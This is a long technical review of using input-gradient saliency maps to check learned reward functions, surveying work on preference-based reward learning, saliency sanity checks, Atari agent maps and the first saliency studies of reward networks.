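# Input-gradient saliency maps as a check on learned reward functions

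## Learned rewards and their input gradients

An input-gradient saliency map of a learned reward function shows how much the reward would rise or fall if each of its inputs changed slightly. Researchers use these maps to check what the function responds to. A neural network fitted to human judgments can score well on test data and still respond to the wrong things, and a person can't identify those things by looking at its millions of weights. Differentiating the network's output with respect to its inputs gives a short list of numbers, one per input, which someone who knows how the reward should respond can compare with what they expect.

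### Why people learn rewards from data

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a sequence of time steps. At each step it receives a state $s$, such as the joint angles and positions of a robot arm or the pixels on a video game screen, and chooses an action $a$. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, $R(s,a)$, or to each whole transition, $R(s,a,s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

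For some tasks the reward is easy to write down. In the simulated task Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target, and the reward is minus the distance to the target, minus the squared size of the action as a penalty for effort. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose reward is hard to write down. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the aim will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. So they fit the formula to data. The result is a *learned reward*, and the function it should match is the *true reward*. In experiments, researchers usually choose a task like Reacher so that they know the true reward, and they hide it from the learner.

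The most direct way to fit a reward network is regression. Training adjusts the network until its outputs come close to the correct rewards supplied for a set of transitions. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this with transitions from an expert policy. Regression needs correct rewards, which are missing in the tasks that call for a learned reward, so it is mostly useful as a favourable test case in the laboratory.

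People find it easier to compare than to score. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better; an answer took three to five seconds. To turn such answers into a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Write $\hat R(\tau)$ for the learned reward added up over trajectory $\tau$. The probability that a person prefers $\tau_B$ to $\tau_A$ is then

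$$P(\tau_B \succ \tau_A) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\tau_B)}{\exp \hat R(\tau_A) + \exp \hat R(\tau_B)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[\hat R(\tau_B)-\hat R(\tau_A)]\right)}.$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap in Elo points between two players predicting how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network weights to maximise the product of the probabilities of the recorded choices over all the labelled pairs, which is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy loss.

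Adding the same constant to both totals leaves the formula unchanged, so preferences cannot determine the reward's zero point. That is harmless here, because adding a constant doesn't change the gradient. A more serious problem is that one comparison carries at most a single bit, as Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, and the learner can explain that bit with any visible feature that happens to fit.

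### What test accuracy leaves open

The usual test of a preference-trained reward is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward or the human labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a distribution of pairs and warns that it may mislead when the agent's own outputs differ from the pairs in the benchmark. This problem arose in the language-model experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), where accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how well each reward model worked for training language models.

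*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical network trained to drive by copying a human. Its camera images show the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the indicator while ignoring pedestrians. It then fails on the road, because the light only comes on after somebody has braked. With the dashboard masked, the same network drives well, even though it has less information.

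Held-out data cannot expose this mistake, because the light goes along with braking there too. De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier driving study, which compared networks with and without access to the car's recent path in a realistic simulator. The network with access predicted held-out human driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove (6.49 against 3.38).

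Those networks are policies, but Michaud and colleagues apply the example to rewards. A network that learns a reward from watching the driver may assign positive reward to braking when the indicator is on. The same fault is now in the objective, and an agent trained on that objective will seek out situations where the fault earns reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low test error but an agent that maximises it gets poor true reward.

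The literature has several overlapping terms for the inputs that cause this, two of which need definitions. A *spurious feature* correlates with the true reward in the training data without determining it. Hwang and colleagues describe a person who always prefers a robot to pick up the large box, in a dataset where every large box is red and every small one is blue. A reward based only on colour reaches zero training error but scores a small red box above a large blue one. Answer length is a standard example in language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that, on mathematical problems, ordinary reward models gave longer responses lower scores. A *distractor feature* is an input that the true reward does not depend on, whether or not the input correlates with anything. The joint speeds in Reacher are distractors, and the brake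 light is both a distractor and a spurious feature.

De Haan and colleagues observe that switching the light on or off by hand would show whether it makes the human driver brake. The same experiment is much easier on the learned reward, because it only requires changing one input to the network while holding the others fixed. The input gradient gives the result of making a very small change of this kind to each input separately, and one computation covers every input.

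### Computing the gradient

Put all the inputs of the reward into one list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. For $R(s,a)$ the list holds the numbers that describe the state and those that describe the action. The input gradient at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives

$$\nabla_x R(x) = \left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_n}\right),$$

and it predicts what small changes $\delta_i$ do to the output:

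$$R(x+\delta) \approx R(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i .$$

A reward $R(s,a,s')$ also takes the next state as input, so each state feature appears twice, once before the action and once after, with a derivative for each. Michaud and colleagues write this gradient as $\partial R/\partial(s,a,s')$. Some rewards should depend on the state before the action, and the saliency map for $s$ can show whether the learned reward does.

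The input gradient is computed with a forward and a backward pass, much as in training. The forward pass feeds one input through the network and produces a reward. In training, the backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer to find how the error depends on each weight, so that the weights can be adjusted. To get the input gradient, one freezes the weights, starts the backward pass from the reward instead of an error, and continues past the first layer to the inputs. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for every input, which saves a lot of computation when the inputs are images. The Atari rewards of Michaud and colleagues take four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, so estimating the derivatives by changing each input separately would take 28,224 extra forward passes.

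Each gradient describes only one moment, so Tien and colleagues generate a trajectory from the policy optimised for the learned reward and compute the gradient at every time step. They display the result as a grid with features along one side and time along the other. Their choice of trajectory is sensible because the map then covers the states the agent actually reaches. A map over the training data could look fine while missing those states.

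### Importance, direction and strength

A map shows which inputs affect the reward (those with a derivative away from zero), whether raising an input raises or lowers the reward, and how steep the effect is. Many published maps omit the direction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced gradient maps for deep image classifiers. To rank pixels by influence, the paper took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept only the largest across the colour channels. Captum, a widely used software library for explaining neural networks, still returns absolute values from its saliency function by default.

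For photographs, there is a decent reason to take the absolute value of the gradient. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a ball gives negative derivatives if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. They found absolute values clearer on photographs, but judged the sign meaningful on handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left absolute-value maps out of their comparison because such maps cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Still, few people have studied the sign itself. *A matter of attitude* (2023) cites only one earlier article that discusses it, and that article does so briefly.

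The inputs to a robot's reward are usually more like the digits than the photographs. Distance to the target, force on a patient's arm and spilled food each have a better direction. A reward that gets the direction backwards is badly wrong, but an absolute-value map would not show the error. A *sign check*, which compares the sign of each derivative with the sign of the true reward's derivative at the same state, therefore needs the signed gradient.

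Gradient signs need to be compared at the same state because the sign for a given input can change between states. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) gives the example of a score over a grid of nine numbers that contains the terms $x_5 - x_5x_2$. The derivative with respect to $x_5$ is $1 - x_2$, so raising $x_5$ raises the score when $x_2$ is 0 and lowers it when $x_2$ is 2. Similarly, in any task with a target that the robot can overshoot, the correct sign reverses as the robot passes the target.

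Strength is the hardest of these to interpret. It depends on units, so measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes its derivative a hundred times smaller. It also differs from how much an input contributes to the total. Ancona and colleagues take a formula for future capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the next dollar should go into the second. But somebody who holds \$100,000 of the first and \$1,000 of the second will get \$105,000 from the first and \$10,000 from the second. In a learned reward, an input with a small derivative can likewise dominate the total if the agent can push it very far, which is why Tien and colleagues plot each feature's range next to its gradient.

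### A reward with two inputs

Suppose a gripper has to reach an object. Its distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1 metre, and the true reward is $-2d$. A lamp on the gripper brightens as it gets closer, and in all the recorded data its brightness is $\ell = 1 - d$. The learned reward is linear:

$$\hat R = w_d\,d + w_\ell\,\ell + b .$$

Its gradient is $(w_d, w_\ell)$, the weights themselves, at every state. Substituting $\ell = 1-d$ gives $\hat R = (w_d - w_\ell)\,d + (w_\ell + b)$, so any weights with $w_d - w_\ell = -2$ and $b = -w_\ell$ match the true reward exactly on everything in the data. There are infinitely many. These are four of them:

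| Learned reward | Signed gradient (distance, lamp) | Absolute values | Distance with the highest reward if the lamp fails ($\ell = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2d$ | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 m |
| $-d + \ell - 1$ | (−1, +1) | (1, 1) | 0 m |
| $2\ell - 2$ | (0, +2) | (0, 2) | all equal |
| $d + 3\ell - 3$ | (+1, +3) | (1, 3) | 1 m |

All four rewards have zero regression error and rank every held-out pair correctly, but their signed gradients differ. The last one rewards the gripper for moving *away* from the object, and only the lamp offsets this. If the lamp breaks, the reward is highest when the gripper is as far from the object as possible. Taking absolute values hides the sign, so the entry for distance is 1, the same as in the second row, where the gripper still goes to the object.

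The gradient in the second row disagrees with the true one on both inputs, yet this reward function would still train a good policy if the lamp were broken. If the agent could switch the lamp on by itself, the same function would reward it for doing so. Whether the disagreement matters depends on what the agent can do, which the derivatives don't show.

A linear reward has the same gradient at every state, so one saliency map shows it completely. A neural network's gradient varies between states, so agreement with the true reward's gradient at the states someone checked may not hold at the states the agent visits. The gradients can also differ even when both rewards have the same best policy. Doubling a reward doubles all its derivatives, for example, and subtler changes can also alter the gradient without changing the best policy. Outside experiments with a known true reward, there is no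 true gradient to compare with, only a person's view that closer is better or that spilling is bad. We therefore need to know when agreement with the true reward's gradient is good evidence that a learned reward is right, and when disagreement is good evidence that it is wrong.

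## Saliency maps for image classifiers and game-playing agents, 2013–2020

The earliest evidence on that question comes from classifiers and predates the first published gradient map of a reward network by more than a decade. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, 2009) explained a prediction by differentiating the predicted probability of a class with respect to each input, keeping the sign of each derivative.

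They tried this on a problem where chemists already knew many of the right signs. The task was to use counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes DNA mutations. They trained a probabilistic classifier on 2,000 compounds and computed the gradient at each of 4,512 others. Toxicophores are substructures that cause mutations, and detoxicophores are substructures that counteract them. Nine of the ten known toxicophores had positive derivatives, and all five known detoxicophores had negative ones. This comparison amounted to a sign check, and it revealed a gap in what the classifier had learned. The derivatives for the tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, were mostly close to zero because very few compounds contained it and the random split had left too few of them in the training set.

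The correct sign also depended on the compound. An epoxide group makes most molecules more likely to cause mutations, but chemists have known since 1983 that it doesn't have this effect in steroids. The classifier's derivative for epoxides was positive for almost all the non-steroids that contained one and just below zero for almost all the steroids. An average over the whole test set would have hidden this difference.

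Baehrens and colleagues also described two places where the gradient can mislead. The first is a point where the predicted probability peaks. Every derivative is zero there, even for the input that decides the class. The second derivatives can still identify that input, but they don't give its effect a direction. The gradient of a smooth reward that peaks at a target is likewise zero at the target. The second place is far from the training data, where their classifier's predicted probability approaches one half. If the classifier predicts a low probability near the edge of the data, the gradient there points outwards, away from every example of the class. Those derivatives were tiny, so anyone comparing signs should also check magnitudes.

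### Maps of photographs

The method became popular through image classifiers, where Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute value of the gradient. They wanted to find the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most, and they expected these to lie on the object. To test this, they entered the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which asks for a box around the object. They treated the most salient 5% of pixels as foreground and the least salient 30% as background, used colour to extend the foreground over the whole object, and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained without any boxes.

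The maps tended to highlight objects, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that only traced outlines in the photograph would also highlight objects, whatever the network had learned.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for exactly this. By then researchers had produced many variants of the gradient map, and the tests covered the following ones besides the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

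- Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images.
- Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass. Wherever the signal passes back through a ReLU (a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), it sets negative values to zero.
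- GradCAM works at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each of that layer's feature maps, uses the averages as weights to add the maps together, and keeps the positive part. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by the guided backpropagation map.

The weight test starts with a trained network's saliency map for an image. The experimenter replaces the top layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map, then does the same for each layer below until every layer is random. For Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, this took 17 stages. If the map stays the same throughout, it cannot depend on what the network learned. In a second version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

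In the label test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. This network can only memorise the labels, and it reached over 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than chance on new images. The experimenter then compares its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit.

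With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of the bird was still plainly visible in the maps after several stages of randomisation. The absolute values kept a high rank correlation with the original map, but the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, which bears directly on sign checks. An analyst looking at absolute values could have mistaken a randomised network for a working one. The image stays visible because both methods multiply by the input. A black background pixel has the value zero, so its product is zero whatever the gradient.

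Even the plain gradient can pick up outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer, where each pixel's derivative depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. Pixels in a uniform region have the same pattern of active units, so they have the same derivative. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the network is untrained.

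*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed that the results of these sanity checks depend on the data. Yona and Greenfeld built images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both produced maps that differed visibly from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these tests to prefer one method to the other.

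Guided backpropagation is also a poor choice for a sign check because it can reverse the sign of the derivative. Suppose a reward network computes $\hat R = 2\max(0,d) - 3\max(0,d)$ from a distance $d$. For positive $d$ this equals $-d$, so the derivative is $-1$ and the network correctly rewards getting closer. Guided backpropagation keeps the $2$, sets the $-3$ to zero and returns $+2$, which has the wrong sign.

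### Blurring the screen of an Atari agent

Atari 2600 games were the usual test bed for agents that learn from pixels, and most early saliency maps of these agents were gradient maps. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these maps hard to read. They argued that a gradient describes the change to the screen that would raise the output fastest, and that this change usually produces a picture the game could never show. They preferred occlusion maps, which are made by removing information from one region of the screen at a time.

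The simplest way to do this is to cover the region with a grey square, but the square adds an edge and a colour of its own. They blurred the region instead. If $I$ is the current frame, $A(I)$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is close to 1 near the chosen location and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

$$I' = I\odot(1-M) + A(I)\odot M,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain. Their agents had two outputs: an actor, which scores the possible actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The saliency of a location is half the squared change in each output,

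$$S_\pi = \tfrac12\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12\left(V(I)-V(I')\right)^2,$$

with $\pi_u$ for the actor's scores and $V$ for the critic's estimate. They sampled every fifth pixel in each direction, which for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels means 256 altered frames and as many forward passes, where a gradient map needs one backward pass. The square also removes the sign. A bright spot on the critic's map shows that the ball affects the estimate, but not whether hiding it makes the estimate go up or down.

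Their main test involved agents that did well for the wrong reason. They encoded a strong "expert" agent's most likely next action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions. These agents could succeed by reading the hint pixels and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same training, but with random values in the hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the experimenters could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The occlusion maps clearly distinguished them in all three games.

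They also showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy:

| | Chose the agent that used the hints | Chose the control agent | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency map | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The maps helped, but about four in ten students still didn't pick the right agent, even though the experimenters had made the fault as obvious as they could.

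The hint pixels are a good test because the experimenters knew the answer, but most of their other interpretations had no such check. In Pong, the map showed high saliency on the agent's own paddle and almost none on the ball, shortly before a shot that the computer opponent could not return. The experimenters concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that worked because the game was deterministic. That may be right, but they didn't test it by varying the game. The map was more useful in Ms. Pac-Man, where low saliency on the ghosts led them to inspect the game's reward and notice that the agent received a reward of zero for being caught.

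### Testing what people read into the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often such interpretations had been tested. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour and made 46 separate claims between them. All 46 claims treated the salient region as what the agent was focusing on. Forty (87%) also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three (7%) were accompanied by a further experiment. Twenty-one of the claims relied on gradient maps, and none of those had been tested. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

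To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues proposed that each one state which object is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They then changed the state of the game and recomputed the map. Unlike blurring pixels, this always produces a possible picture, because the game itself draws the new screen. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which the experimenter can set every object's position, and ran each test with gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

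The most famous claim was that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. Digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks lets a player bounce the ball along the top, and researchers based the claim on maps that highlight the area around the tunnel. If the claim is right, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that saliency on the tunnel weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still didn't return. The saliency depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence. This refutes the general claim, though an agent might still have learned to aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them.

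Their second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. They reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the network did depend on the score. But the score's saliency followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps, and the reported values for gradient maps were 0.26 to 0.29. The maps correctly identified the score as an input that mattered, but gave almost no indication of how changing it would affect the agent's play.

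The third test examined whether enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player, as they had appeared to do to people watching the game. The relationship was weak at best and not causal. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency on the object maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04. On the gradient maps, moving the enemies had no effect.

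They concluded that saliency maps are exploratory tools for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested with experiments. In all three cases, the error was in inferring a claim about concepts or behaviour from the map. Part of that inference is unnecessary when the inputs already have names, since a derivative with respect to "distance to the target" needs no interpretation of pixels. The Amidar score result still applies, because a learned reward's gradient doesn't show how an agent trained on that reward will behave.

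### Gradient maps as a debugging tool

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared gradient methods on agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. They found plain gradients very noisy and poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation did best, with highlights that stayed on the relevant objects in most frames.

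Their best evidence came from debugging an agent whose network had two branches, one estimating the value of the current state and the other the advantage of each action. The agent scored over 3,000 points, about as well as a comparable network that worked properly, so its score did not reveal a problem. Maps of the separate branches showed strong but chaotic gradients on the value side, which led them to two coding errors there: a layer connected to the wrong place and a mistake in how the branches merged. In another agent, the maps showed that only the first three layers were learning, and replacing the later ones fixed the problem.

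Rosynski and colleagues concluded that their results refuted the view that guided backpropagation acts as an edge detector, at least for reinforcement learning. The bug does show that guided backpropagation maps can reveal something about a particular network. But Rosynski and colleagues judged the methods largely by how steady and recognisable the highlights looked, and Adebayo and colleagues had shown that a map can look right even when the network is random. A steadier map also doesn't help with a sign check if the method has changed the signs.

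### Comparisons since 2025

Beylier, Selder and colleagues observe in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that researchers still typically make maps for a few frames from a trained agent and interpret them by eye. They knew of only two earlier studies that had moved towards a systematic, quantitative analysis. In their own study, they added up the saliency on each object, averaged these totals over 50 inputs, and tracked the averages through training. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, back to the input. They repeated their main experiments with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blur maps.

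The four methods showed similar trends but assigned different shares of saliency to each part of the screen. In a custom version of Pong, with 50 trained agents for each variant of the game, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring each put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put more of it on the objects. The other three methods also gave more weight to the displayed score, possibly because saliency from the nearby paddle spilled onto it. In Breakout, all four methods showed that DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from stored experience, relied on the bricks much more than A2C and PPO, which don't. Relevance propagation put about 60% of the saliency on the bricks for the first pair and about 20% for the second.

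Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks, a kind of test most of the earlier papers had not run. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall affected none of them. In this case, comparing the agents' maps on the same inputs did predict which agents would fail. In a task where a simulated arm presses buttons, plain gradients showed more saliency on the buttons for agents trained with moving buttons than for agents trained with fixed ones. Relevance propagation had shown the same difference, but with gradients it was not statistically conclusive.

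*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, similarly argues that attribution methods help with triage, debugging and initial audits, but that they can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction and cannot by themselves explain a network's internal computation.

The main obstacle to checking saliency maps is still the lack of a known right answer. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) observe that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only where they had planted the feature themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program that exactly reproduces the original on 64 games, so researchers can check an attribution against a fully known mechanism. However, that mechanism is the console's, not a trained network's. A sign check on a learned reward is less ambitious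 and needs only a known true reward.

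## The first saliency maps of reward networks, 2020

Michaud and colleagues knew the true reward in all of their experiments. They trained networks to reproduce it, made saliency maps of those networks, and then tested their interpretations of the maps by feeding the networks hand-made inputs. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. That appears to be true of gradient maps, but *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) had included occlusion maps of eight learned Atari rewards in an appendix twenty months earlier.

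### Why inspect the reward and not the policy

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. If the agent does badly, they can't tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to find a good policy. A distance measure called EPIC compares a learned reward directly with the true one, but it works only when the true reward is known. Michaud and colleagues wanted to find faults in a learned reward before anyone trained an agent on it.

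In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out two practical problems with evaluating a reward by training an agent on it. Training in a complex environment takes a lot of computation, so comparing several candidate rewards is slow. People also want to reuse a reward in environments that work differently, and they can't train an agent in every one.

Michaud and colleagues also expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies. They borrow an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict where the drive will end. As agents become more capable, their policies should become more complicated, while the human aims behind the rewards stay about as complicated as they are now.

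This argument is about objectives, and it applies only to networks that represent their objectives simply, which learned rewards often don't. Jenner and Gleave found that a reward learned from preferences looked very noisy even in a small gridworld. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) describe a learned reward that often gave different values to situations that looked alike. The better reason for inspecting the reward is that an agent's failure is ambiguous.

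One way to interpret a complicated network is to fit a simpler model to it, such as a decision tree, and examine that model instead. Russell and Santos had done this with reward functions in 2019. Michaud and colleagues objected that the simpler model might leave out the fault someone is looking for, so they examined the network itself.

### A reward for a missing goal

The first environment Michaud and colleagues used was a gridworld, a small board that an agent crosses one cell at a time. Each observation was an 11 by 11 pixel greyscale image. At the start of each episode, the environment placed a goal block at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent received a reward of 1 when it covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward network $R(s,s')$ took the images from before and after each move, 242 inputs in total. Michaud and colleagues fitted it by regression to the correct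 rewards on an expert's moves.

The code for the true reward finds the goal in image $s$ and then checks whether the agent covers that position in image $s'$. A network that worked the same way would respond to the goal's pixel in $s$ as well as to the agent's position in $s'$. In the maps of six transitions, however, the gradient was far larger in $s'$ than in $s$. Michaud and colleagues conjectured that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 otherwise.

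That rule is never wrong in this environment, because there is only one goal and it disappears from the image only when the agent stands on it. Every held-out transition from the same game would therefore fit the rule.

The maps displayed only the magnitude of the gradient, so they couldn't show whether a visible goal raised or lowered the reward. To find the direction, Michaud and colleagues used *counterfactual inputs*, which are constructed inputs that differ from real ones in a chosen respect. They built three transitions on which the true reward and the conjectured rule disagree:

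| Constructed transition | True reward | Conjectured rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | large and negative |

The network's output differed from the true reward on every transition tested. It fit the conjecture on the first two transitions but not on the third, where it was large and negative. Michaud and colleagues so revised their description to say that the network gives negative reward when goals are present, instead of positive reward when they are absent.

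Even the revised description is rough. The simplest formula that fits the first two rows is one minus the number of goals still visible. With two goals on the board and the agent on neither, this formula gives −1, but the network's output in that situation was only slightly negative.

One part of the conjecture rests on the map alone, because removing the goal or adding more goals changes both images and so doesn't separate the effect of $s$ from the effect of $s'$. Changing one image while keeping the other fixed would have separated them, and it would have been easy to do. Someone might also object that images with no goal or many goals never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues raised this problem about saliency methods that alter pixels, because the network's function may not be well defined on the altered images. The objection has some force for the row with many goals but less for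 the row with two, because Michaud and colleagues later built a playable version of the game with a goal in each corner, and the network made the same kind of errors there.

A strict sign check wasn't possible in this game because the true reward depends on which cell the agent occupies and has no useful derivative with respect to pixel brightness. The signed gradient might still have suggested the direction of the effect, but a goal is either in a cell or not, so adding one is a more informative test than making a pixel slightly brighter.

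In the version with two goals, the network's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative at other times, where the true values are 1 and 0. In both versions of the game, agents trained on the learned reward still collected almost exactly as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal gave the highest learned reward available.

Michaud and colleagues also describe a game where the same network would fail, in which touching a certain object removes every goal from the board. The learned reward would lead the agent straight to that object, and the agent would collect no true reward. They didn't build this game, but the prediction follows from the network's output of nearly 1 on the board without a goal. The saliency map and the agent's good performance would not have been enough to predict this failure.

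### The ball and the score display

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues switched to the occlusion maps of Greydanus and colleagues, which blur one region of the screen at a time. They argued that gradient maps work best when the inputs are largely independent. On an Atari screen, the relevant objects cover blocks of neighbouring pixels, and a reward may hardly change when only one of those pixels does.

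They also tried integrated gradients, Guided GradCAM, DeepLift and Shapley values, and found that all four performed poorly. DeepLift traces how far each unit's activity departs from its activity on a reference input, and Shapley values average an input's contribution over the different orders in which one could add the inputs. The researchers published no measurements for these comparisons, so the finding rests on their experience with a few networks, though Guided GradCAM had already failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

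The Atari networks computed $R(s')$ from only the observation after the move, which consisted of the four latest frames. They were again trained by regression on the correct rewards, which were 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, the most salient region tended to be the ball. This makes sense, since the player scores when the ball hits a brick, and four frames show where the ball is and which way it is moving. In Seaquest, the most consistently salient region was the score display.

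Seaquest and Breakout update the displayed score at different times. Seaquest changes it in the same step as the reward, so the newest frame shows different digits from the older frames. A network can detect this change without being able to read the digits. Breakout updates the score one step later, after the network has had to predict the reward, so the digits don't help.

Michaud and colleagues then erased the score and ran the same networks again. The Breakout reward still gave 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest reward became much noisier. Both results fit the maps, and the test is good because erasing the score leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

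Other researchers had anticipated the problem. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven of their Atari games because a network could trivially infer the reward from it. They also removed the count of enemy ships from BeamRider and the speedometer from Enduro. Brown and colleagues masked the score and remaining lives, and in Seaquest they also masked the oxygen meter and the number of rescued divers. The Seaquest map shows the result of training a reward network without this masking.

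Finally, Michaud and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps on each reward and measured their returns under the true reward. All the learned rewards came from training with the score visible.

| Game | Score display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | erased | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
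| Seaquest | shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | erased | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

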